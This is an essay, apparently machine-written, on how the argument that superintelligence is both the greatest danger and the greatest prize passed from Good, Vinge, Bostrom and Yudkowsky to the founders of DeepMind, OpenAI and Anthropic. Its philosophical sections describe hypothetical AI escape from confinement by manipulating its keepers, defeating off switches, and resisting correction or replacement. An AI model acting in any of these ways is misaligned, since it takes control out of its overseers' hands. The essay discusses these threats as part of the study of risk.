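# Promise and peril in the reasoning of frontier AI developers

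## The argument that superintelligence is both the greatest danger and the greatest prize

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Leaders of several companies trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have said that it could cause human extinction but could also bring enormous benefits. They have offered these two claims together as a reason for careful people to build it. Statisticians, novelists and philosophers developed this reasoning between the 1960s and the 2010s, in texts that several of the companies' founders later read.

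I. J. Good gave this argument its first well-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined this as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

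The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage tend to leave out both the opening sentence and the condition. Readers of the shortened version miss that Good believed in 1965 that humanity needed the machine to get through the Cold War and that nobody yet knew how to control it. He had held a similar view for years. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), traced it to a 1959 paper in which Good wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

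Later authors supplied most of the detail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium, the computer scientist and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), discusses what goals a superintelligence should have and whether to hurry or delay its arrival. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the subject to a wide public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which became a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Miles Brundage (2015) reviewed Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and found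 it markedly more rigorous and comprehensive than the earlier literature.

### Four premises and a conclusion

In a set of questions and answers about his book, Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, wrote of the "intertwined promise and peril of technology", and "promise-and-peril argument" is a fair name for what these authors share. None of them wrote it out in quite this form:

1. Superintelligence would bring benefits greater than those of any earlier invention. All five authors defend this.
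2. It could also destroy humanity or leave it permanently far worse off. Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend this at length. Good packs it into his condition about docility, and Kurzweil spends more effort on the perils of other technologies.
3. The people who build it can reduce the danger by taking care. Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend this. Good hoped it was true and Vinge half believed it.
4. Abstention, a choice not to build superintelligence, is either impossible or too costly. Vinge and Yudkowsky argue that permanent abstention is impossible, and Bostrom thinks it unlikely to last. Good thought in 1965 that it would cost humanity its survival. Kurzweil argues that it would forfeit the benefits and make the dangers worse.

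Conclusion: people should build superintelligence, carefully, rather than give it up.

The claim that abstention is either impossible or would mean giving up large benefits covers two cases with different implications. If abstention is impossible, the size of the benefits hardly matters, because care would be worth taking even if the technology offered none. If abstention is possible, someone has to weigh the benefits humanity would forgo against the danger that would remain after every precaution. The conclusion also leaves open who should build the technology, and when.

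### One source for the benefit and the danger

Both halves of the argument start from the observation that intelligence is the source of human power over the world. Yudkowsky complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a clever professor when they should think of the difference between humans and mice. Humans had no great advantage in claws or teeth, but they beat the lions by inventing weapons. On this reasoning, a system as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals would be better than people at research, and also at strategy and persuasion.

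Bostrom expects a superintelligence to speed up every other field, and finds it hard to think of a problem that it could not solve or at least help with. He names disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering, and adds indefinite lifespan as a possible benefit. Yudkowsky considers even a cure for cancer too small a hope. He sees the underlying problem as people's inability to program biological cells, and argues that a system that solved it would deal with cancer, diabetes and obesity as special cases. Kurzweil adds radical life extension and manufacturing so cheap that it would end material want. These hopes are untested inferences from a definition of superintelligence. They assume that a shortage of good thinking holds research back more than slow experiments or scarce materials do.

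The fears come from the same power. Vinge thought that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He saw physical extinction as one possibility, and perhaps not the worst, given how people treat animals. *Superintelligence* begins with a similar comparison. Just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans would come to depend more on the machines.

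Bostrom argues that a very intelligent system could do harm because high intelligence does not bring human motives with it. His famous example is a system whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal, and the system becomes powerful enough to defeat any attempt at correction. Without any hatred, it turns first the earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. A paper from the Singularity Institute warns that an indifferent AI might take scarce resources that humans need to survive and put them to other uses. Bostrom also lists less dramatic failures. The builders might make a system that serves only themselves, or one that creates a world that looks desirable but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

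Unlike the others discussed here, Kurzweil illustrates the peril with an engineered virus, and he wants a national programme to defend against it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) pointed out in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* that the book describes threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail, along with possible defences, but does not adequately address the threat from AI itself.

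### Whether care can reduce the danger

Most of these writers reject confinement as a way to make the system safe. Vinge imagines a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" for the masters that happened to lead to release. Vinge also doubts strict built-in rules, because rules tight enough to be safe would make the system less able, and competition would then favour systems without them. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good explained why an off switch might not work either. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people must watch the motivation of machines, as they should with politicians.

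For these writers, then, care mostly means getting the system's goals right before it becomes powerful. Bostrom argues that this could work. A system whose top goal is X has reason not to replace it with Y, because the change would make X less likely to be achieved. A system that starts out friendly would therefore stay friendly. The paperclip system would likewise keep its goal of making paperclips, so the goal has to be right at the start. Bostrom limits the argument to systems with a definite, explicitly stated top goal, and grants that humans may have none. The large neural networks of the 2020s acquire their aims in training, and nobody writes those aims down as a single goal, so the argument does not straightforwardly apply to them.

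Yudkowsky anticipated that difficulty. Civil engineers cannot predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry thirty tons, but they can choose a design that they know will. He wanted AI developers to do the same, and he thought that neural networks, whose makers could not follow how they worked, had "basic incompatibilities" with this approach. He most feared a catastrophe in which researchers assemble a powerful system from parts that happen to work and mistakenly believe, without any detailed account of why, that it will be friendly. Good had been less concerned about the method. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, which was closer to what the industry went on to build.

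*Superintelligence* calls this difficulty the control problem and adds that humanity will probably have only one chance to solve it, since an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2015), in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, disputed the view that ethical behaviour is especially hard to implement. The case for careful building is stronger if Davis is right, but if the problem is much harder than Bostrom supposed, the same premises begin to favour not building, or at least waiting.

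### Why not simply refrain

Samuel Butler, an early writer on the subject, did recommend abstention. In an 1863 essay, the first entry in lukeprog's timeline, he predicted that machines would supplant humanity and called for destroying them all. Vinge, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, writing between 1993 and 2008, thought such advice either useless or harmful.

Vinge argues most bluntly that if the technology is possible, it will arrive, even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. He reasons that each advance in automation gives such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Bostrom says more mildly that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will likely develop it eventually, so humanity will probably have to take the gamble one day.

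Yudkowsky develops the claim by sorting strategies according to how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs one capable, well-funded group. A majoritarian strategy needs most of the world to go along, and a unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. Giving up a technology tends to require unanimity, which he considers impossible. Building a friendly system first might be a local task. If the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement determines everything that follows, only one group has to succeed, but it must do so on its first try and before anyone else builds to a lower standard. He notes that raising a hundred million dollars is not easy, but is far easier than global political change. This turns advice to humanity into an argument that a single laboratory could act on.

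Kurzweil argues that relinquishing these technologies would deprive society of their benefits and drive the work underground, leaving responsible scientists without the tools to defend everyone else. He criticizes hesitation more harshly in his book, where he writes that even small delays can condemn millions of people to continued suffering and death. He points to the millions who die of heart disease every year.

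The claim that superintelligence cannot be prevented is the least supported part of the argument. Vinge and Bostrom each give it a few sentences, and neither examines a case in which governments did restrain a technology. Even if nobody can prevent superintelligence forever, it does not follow that nobody can postpone it, and Yudkowsky himself advises considering how far technologies can be sped up or slowed down.

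In 1998, Good wrote in a biographical note for an award that he now suspected "survival" in the first sentence of his paper should read "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to keep the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings," he wrote in the note, which was in the third person. It was not read out at the ceremony, and Barrat later found it among Good's papers. Good still believed that no one could stop building the machines, but he no longer believed that care would help, and without that belief his argument doesn't support any advice about what to do.

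### What a delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, another 2003 paper, Bostrom considered how much delay, if delay is possible, is worth accepting for the sake of safety. The paper begins with the good that is lost when a beneficial technology arrives later. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives, and whatever burns before such a civilisation reaches them is gone.

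Bostrom estimates the lives lost to delay in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that contains our own. He assumes it has about 10¹³ stars. If computers powered by a single star can perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human mind needs about 10¹⁷, then all the stars together could sustain 10³⁸ minds at a time. Each century of delay therefore loses around 10³⁸ lives, or some 10²⁹ every second. If computers could not house minds but ten billion biological people could live around each star, the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives per second.

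This looks like an overwhelming case for haste, and Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion from it. A delay costs a sliver of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe costs all of it. (An existential risk, in his definition, is a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, which is broad enough that giving up superintelligence for ever might itself count as a catastrophe.) The comparison takes one multiplication. Suppose that the resources would last T years and that a civilisation would draw on them at a steady rate. A delay of d years then forfeits the fraction d/T of the total value. Lowering existential risk by an amount p raises the chance of getting that value by p. The two roughly balance when

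d = p × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is only one billion years and p is one percentage point, or 0.01, then d is 10 million years. This is why Bostrom states that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Realistic delays are far shorter, so much smaller reductions in risk would justify them. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one part in a hundred million.

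This calculation depends on the impersonal view, which holds that future lives count no matter who lives them, including people who may never exist. Bostrom addresses utilitarians first, but he argues that the result holds for anyone who thinks that value adds up across lives and does not shrink merely because it lies in the future. He argues that it still holds if both conditions are weakened somewhat. People who don't think vast numbers of merely possible lives should settle practical questions can reject the argument by rejecting the impersonal view. Those who accept the argument should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict.

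In his other paper of that year, Bostrom nevertheless recommends building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought an early arrival would lower the total risk, because he expected a superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangerous inventions, above all nanotechnology. If waiting lowers the total risk instead, the impersonal view favours waiting.

*Astronomical Waste* then considers the same question under the person-affecting view, which holds that what matters is how an act affects people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, the trillions who might otherwise have been born don't count, and extinction is terrible only for the people it happens to. Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive will live long enough to enjoy the distant future. Sudden extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the roughly six billion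 people alive when he wrote. He considers that loss comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, which makes reducing existential risk a very important concern but not one that overrides all others.

Bostrom's other supposition, which has a larger effect, is that advanced technology might arrive soon enough to halt ageing in people who are alive today. He thinks it overconfident to put the chance of this below about one per cent. Those people could then have enormously long and rich lives ahead of them. Avoiding catastrophe would matter even more to them than before, because they would have more to lose, but they would lose just as much by dying of old age the year before the technology arrived. On this view, Bostrom writes, it is not enough that humankind survives; "it is crucial that extant people be saved". Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against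 the certainty that people will go on dying in the meantime, and so has a reason for speed that almost disappears on the impersonal view.

Bostrom's 2003 paper gives no figure for that balance, but a rough estimate is possible. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or around 0.75 per cent. If a safe superintelligence would end nearly all such deaths for everyone alive when it arrived, a one-year delay would be about as bad for existing people as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. Reducing that risk by a full percentage point would therefore justify a delay of little more than a year, whereas on the impersonal view it would justify a delay of over 10 million years. The assumption is generous and the real figure could be very different, as Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing shows, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large. Many people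 hold a mixture of the two views, and Bostrom said in 2003 only that mixed views might favour either side.

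## How the argument reached the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI

Writings by three founders of DeepMind and OpenAI show that they knew the literature on superintelligence before they started their companies. Shane Legg of DeepMind cited Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky in his doctoral thesis. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's first co-chairs, publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The evidence about the other founders is weaker. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, sought funding at a conference of people who expected superintelligence. He almost certainly heard the argument there, but that doesn't show that it influenced him.

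### Legg's thesis

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, worked mainly on the mathematics of an idealised agent that, given infinite computing power, would learn to act as well as possible in a very wide range of settings. He left the questions of whether people could build anything like it, and whether they should, to the closing chapter. He saw no reason to think the brain was the limit. Microchip wires in 2008 carried signals about four million times faster than the brain's wiring. A crude estimate put the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of the day managed 10¹⁵. If the estimate was a hundred times too low, Legg wrote, a powerful enough computer was about ten years away. He made no firm prediction, but argued that even a small chance of superintelligence in the foreseeable future was reason to start preparing, because the consequences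 would be immense and ethical thinking tends to lag behind technology.

He names the people who influenced him. He quotes Good on the intelligence explosion but, like many others, ends the quotation just before Good's condition that the machine be docile. He calls the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on the safe development of powerful AI, describes Yudkowsky's work there, and lists Bostrom among the notable people who had warned of the danger.

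Legg accepted that such machines could bring great wealth or a nightmare, and that careful preparation might decide which. In the final section, "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?", his only answer is that people should get ready. He did not argue that nobody could prevent the machines, or that careful people should hurry to build them first. He asked the same question at the end of a public talk in London, *Machine super intelligence* (2009). By then, according to The Lecture List, he had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A year later he co-founded DeepMind to build such machines.

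Legg still worried about AI after co-founding DeepMind. In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, which NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* calls revealing, he ranked AI among the top risks of the century. He also gave a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028, TIME reports. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up the arrival and risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches humans at most intellectual work) to see how people reacted, since many found the subject "completely bonkers".

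### Thiel, Tallinn and the sale to Google

DeepMind's first money came from the same circle. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, says Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the 2010 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded it. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, say he found a chess board in the living room at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco townhouse, which was lucky because he had once been the second-best player of his age in the world. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's co-founders and helping the company reach Thiel. DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

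These introductions show who knew whom, but they are weaker evidence of what anyone believed. By Hodson's account, Hassabis spoke about method, arguing that AI researchers should borrow the brain's general ways of processing information without copying its wiring. Thiel had told the previous year's summit that he feared a robot uprising less than he feared that the singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Thiel, who provided most of DeepMind's initial funding, thus shared Kurzweil's impatience for the benefits and treated the danger as secondary.

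Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, fits the argument better, but he played a small part. He pointed out in a comment on a post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

DeepMind's mission, to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, covered only the promise of AI. The peril was addressed in the terms of its sale to Google, which bought the company for $600 million in January 2014. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. Its membership was secret, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about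 the agreement, so the agreement's real force is hard to judge. But the founders evidently wanted it, and it added to the older argument. Good and Vinge had asked whether anyone could control the machine, and DeepMind's founders, who wanted protection from their own buyer, also asked which people would control it.

Musk was already an investor in DeepMind, and according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, he tried to buy it but lost to Google. Hassabis chose between them mainly by who could credibly supply enough computing power. The reviewer dates Musk's dislike of Hassabis from that rejection.

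### From a warning to a plan

Two remarks Musk made about AI in 2014 concern only its danger. In August he recommended Bostrom's new book on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he called AI humanity's biggest existential threat.

In early 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises startups. His *Technology predictions* listed famous failed predictions, such as an admiral's assurance that the atomic bomb would never go off, and ended with the belief of "many otherwise smart people" that superhuman machine intelligence was ridiculous. He had just argued against that belief in two posts called "Machine intelligence".

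The first post describes superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine might remove people to get the resources they use, without hating them, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. This is close to Bostrom's reasoning about paperclips, and Bostrom's influence is clear here because Altman calls *Superintelligence* the best thing he has seen on the subject. He thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who traced Good's early views as lukeprog, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for reading drafts.

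In the second post, Altman asked governments to fund safety research and monitor the companies working on such systems. He wanted regulators to require safeguards past a certain point, such as keeping the work on computers with no network connection and having a human approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, but thought them worth trying. In an ideal world, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", though he did not specify who the good guys were.

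In his 2015 posts, Altman accepts the danger in full and treats the arrival of superintelligence as very likely. He is only half confident that care would help. He also plays down the benefits, granting that superintelligence could solve many of humanity's serious problems, "but in my opinion it is not the default case". He adds a role for the state but does not propose building anything. His tone has changed a great deal since then. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes him predicting that superintelligence will be "hugely positive".

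Within three months Altman sent Musk such a proposal. His email of 25 May 2015 is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collect messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and by OpenAI itself. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-like pay if it worked.

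Vinge had also claimed that nobody can stop AI, and the idea that one capable group might settle the matter resembles Yudkowsky's local strategy. Altman names neither of them in the email, so the resemblance doesn't establish that he drew on their work. He leaves out the benefits and the danger of AI, presumably because Musk needed no persuading of either. He adds a distrust of Google. Yudkowsky's strategy required a group that was more careful than everyone else, while Altman asks only that the group not be Google, and he gives no reason for thinking that Google would do worse.

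Starting a second project lowers the chance that Google gets there first, but it may also speed Google up, which Altman does not mention. The plan makes the world safer only if the first effect outweighs the second.

A month later, Altman added details to his plan for the lab. It should create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", since a future in which many people held the technology seemed safest to him. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was unclear. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology founders Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman and Musk had also been preparing a public letter on regulation, which Altman now advised holding back until the lab was under way.

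### The founding announcement

OpenAI's first public statement went through several drafts. One of them, *Introducing YC AI*, was written in November 2015, when the project still belonged to YC Research, Y Combinator's research arm. *Introducing YC AI* compares AGI to the International Space Station and says that humankind should achieve it together and the world should own it. It also warns of problems "ranging from job displacement to existential risk".

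The version of the announcement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December does not mention existential risk. Instead, OpenAI wrote that human-level AI could do society more good than anyone can easily picture, and could do just as much harm "if built or used incorrectly". It also argued that nobody can predict when such AI will come within reach, and that when it does, a leading research institution ought to exist that can put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

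These few lines contain most of the promise-and-peril argument. The founders assume that human-level AI will arrive, and they present its benefits and dangers together. The phrase about building it incorrectly implies that building it correctly would avoid the damage. They no longer mention Google, which Altman gave in his email as the reason for the project, but they keep the worry about an institution that puts itself first.

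The announcement adds two remedies, nonprofit status and broad distribution. Nonprofit status was meant to free the research from any duty to make money. OpenAI also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. OpenAI's page now lacks the word "safely". Much of this came from Musk, who largely drafted the mission, according to The Verge's summary of exhibits from the 2026 trial.

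OpenAI's founders hoped that many people would hold the technology, so that no one could dominate the rest. Greg Brockman, the lab's chief technology officer, explained the reasoning to a magazine's fact checker in March 2016, saying that many agents of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This approach is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's local strategy, which relied on a single careful group.

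Spreading the technology is a sensible defence against a tyrant, but if the main danger is an accident, it multiplies the places where one can happen. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) made this point with a story about people so afraid of one country monopolising atomic weapons that they send every household instructions for a cheap bomb. The bomb destroys a hemisphere unless the builder gets it exactly right.

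Someone sent that essay to Musk, and on 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to him and the other leaders. Sutskever accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that if AI improved very suddenly once it reached a certain level, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. The "open" in the name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, though sharing the science was right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Three weeks after the announcement, he and Sutskever privately regarded open research as a temporary policy.

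### Distrust of DeepMind, then of each other

OpenAI's launch announcement did not mention Google, but the founders' private letters mention it often. Metz and colleagues begin their history with an argument about AI between Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

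The *OpenAI Email Archives* contain several statements of this fear but no real evidence for it. Hassabis had by then tried to keep AGI out of Google's sole control, which is at least some reason to doubt it. Musk may have known things he did not write down. He had also lost DeepMind to Google, and that grievance may have affected his view of his rival's intentions.

In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They said that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, and that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because they did not understand why he wanted to be chief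 executive so much.

Their letter shows a problem with distrust as a reason to build. Anyone who thinks the current leaders are unfit to control superintelligence has a reason to start another company, and the founder of that company gives someone else the same reason to start another.

### The Charter

OpenAI's most considered statement of its reasoning is the Charter of April 2018. Brockman had anticipated it in an email to Musk and the others that January, urging more work on safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan of people who preferred defeat to annihilation, and to be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race.

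In its Charter, OpenAI says it is concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

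The Charter is the only founding document that addresses the step missing from Altman's email. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued that care could reduce the danger, and the Charter adds that care may include giving up. It also says that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build beneficial AGI. It names no rival, and it replaces the earlier claim that AGI cannot be stopped with the weaker assumption that somebody will build it.

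However, OpenAI would judge for itself whether the other project shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to winning. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, whose leader Brockman and Sutskever had described a few months earlier as a possible dictator. Because the promise applied only to a rival they trusted, it required little of them while they distrusted DeepMind.

By contrast, another clause of the Charter says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AGI's effect on society, since policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This new premise was consequential because Legg's advice to prepare could also have led to a research institute or a campaign for regulation. If only those who can build the most capable systems have any influence, everyone who wants to make AI safe has to join the race and stay near the front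 until it is time to stop. Anthropic's founders later relied on much the same premise.

OpenAI repeated the promise for some years. When it set up a capped-profit company in 2019, it said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation even if investors got nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as a commitment to assist others "instead of racing with them". Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He expects only that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further.

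### Ambition, talent and money

The founders had read the argument, but that does not show how much it motivated them. Hassabis is the clearest case of a founder with an older motive. In 1997, long before DeepMind, he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the greatest human Go player. He ran a games studio and took a doctorate in neuroscience, apparently as steps towards AI, and DeepMind's AlphaGo won its famous match in 2016. Hodson found that he cared about money only as a means to his life's work. In describing Mallaby's book, Penguin Random House mentions scientists who pursue AI because they cannot resist "the sweetness of discovery" and others who want money, and a person could have either motive without believing that AI is dangerous.

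OpenAI's public documents are weak evidence of motive because they were also recruiting material. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The moral claim worked well for recruiting. Altman reported that new staff joked that DeepMind's counteroffers "unfortunately" lacked "do the right thing". In his January 2018 email asking for a better-red-than-dead outlook, Brockman also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

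The private letters are better evidence, but they were also written for an audience. Altman sent his case for a lab outside Google to Musk, who was rich, publicly frightened of AI and at odds with Google, and whose support Altman wanted. Altman may still have believed everything he wrote. The best sign that his fears were real is that he had published them months earlier, when he had no laboratory to promote. One commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* complains that such correspondence never contains a reasoned discussion of how the plan is supposed to work. Another replies that this is overstated, since Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's book and had each met him in 2015.

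Pay is mixed evidence of what motivated OpenAI's founders. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year, raised that by $100,000 the day after the launch, and added a small share of Y Combinator's stock. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. People who turn down that much money want something else, but it could as easily be good colleagues and freedom to publish as the safety of mankind. Money mattered more by 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever admitted in a letter that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions during the talks with Musk. In the same letter they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

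By 2019 Brockman and Sutskever were giving the argument as their own reason for working at OpenAI. In *The OpenAI Mission*, they compare AGI to an extremely effective company, which can do enormous good with the right goals and great damage without them. One of them writes of its "extreme upside and downside" and calls making it go well the most important problem he can imagine contributing to. They published this on the day OpenAI announced a structure for raising more capital. By then OpenAI needed money for its mission and also relied on the mission to raise money, so people outside the company could not easily tell which was the real aim.

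The argument most likely influenced the founders in different ways. Legg and Altman had put their fears in writing before they had companies to defend. For Hassabis, the evidence made public so far suggests that the argument mattered less than a scientific ambition he had held since his youth. For all of them, it resolved the conflict between thinking the technology might kill everyone and continuing to build it, and it allowed them to hire the best people in the field to help.

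### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Two of OpenAI's founders later used the reasoning against OpenAI. Musk left its board in February 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in July he announced a new AI company, xAI. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but since that did not seem realistic, he would build a better alternative to what Google and OpenAI were making. Altman had made the same argument in his 2015 email, but OpenAI was now among the companies that should not develop superintelligence first. Musk also had his own theory of safety, which was that an AI whose main aim was to understand the universe would keep humanity alive because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

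Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. The founders called building a safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of the time, and said the company would make no other product, so that commercial pressure could not distract it. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They named no rival, but by advertising their freedom from product cycles they implied a contrast with at least one other company.

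## The case for careful developers building it

Anthropic's founders have made the fullest case that people who fear superintelligence should build it themselves. They left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started a competitor with safety as its stated purpose. OpenAI's leaders have argued similarly, and by the autumn of 2026 senior figures at both companies were also saying that the industry should slow down.

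### The break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its research director. His team built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for a history of the split between them, which To Vima republished in 2026. Some of the quarrels they describe were about how to handle a dangerous technology. In 2017 a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the other AI companies and eventually help bring about an international regime for advanced AI. This gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

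Other quarrels were about power and credit. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay only if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge. He kept Brockman off the language-model project, and he was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman had not told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. When Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Amodei said he would need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. These motives are hard to separate from worries about safety, since anyone who thinks his colleagues are unfit to control AGI will also care who is in charge.

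In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. "Market" companies such as OpenAI hoped to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. "Public-good" companies would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. He then left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others, and they founded Anthropic in 2021.

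In a June 2026 interview reported in Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026), Amodei explained the decision more simply, saying he saw no point in arguing with people he did not trust and whose vision he did not share. OpenAI's founders had felt much the same about Google. Distrust explains why a new company appeared, but not why it would make anyone safer.

### Safety research at the frontier

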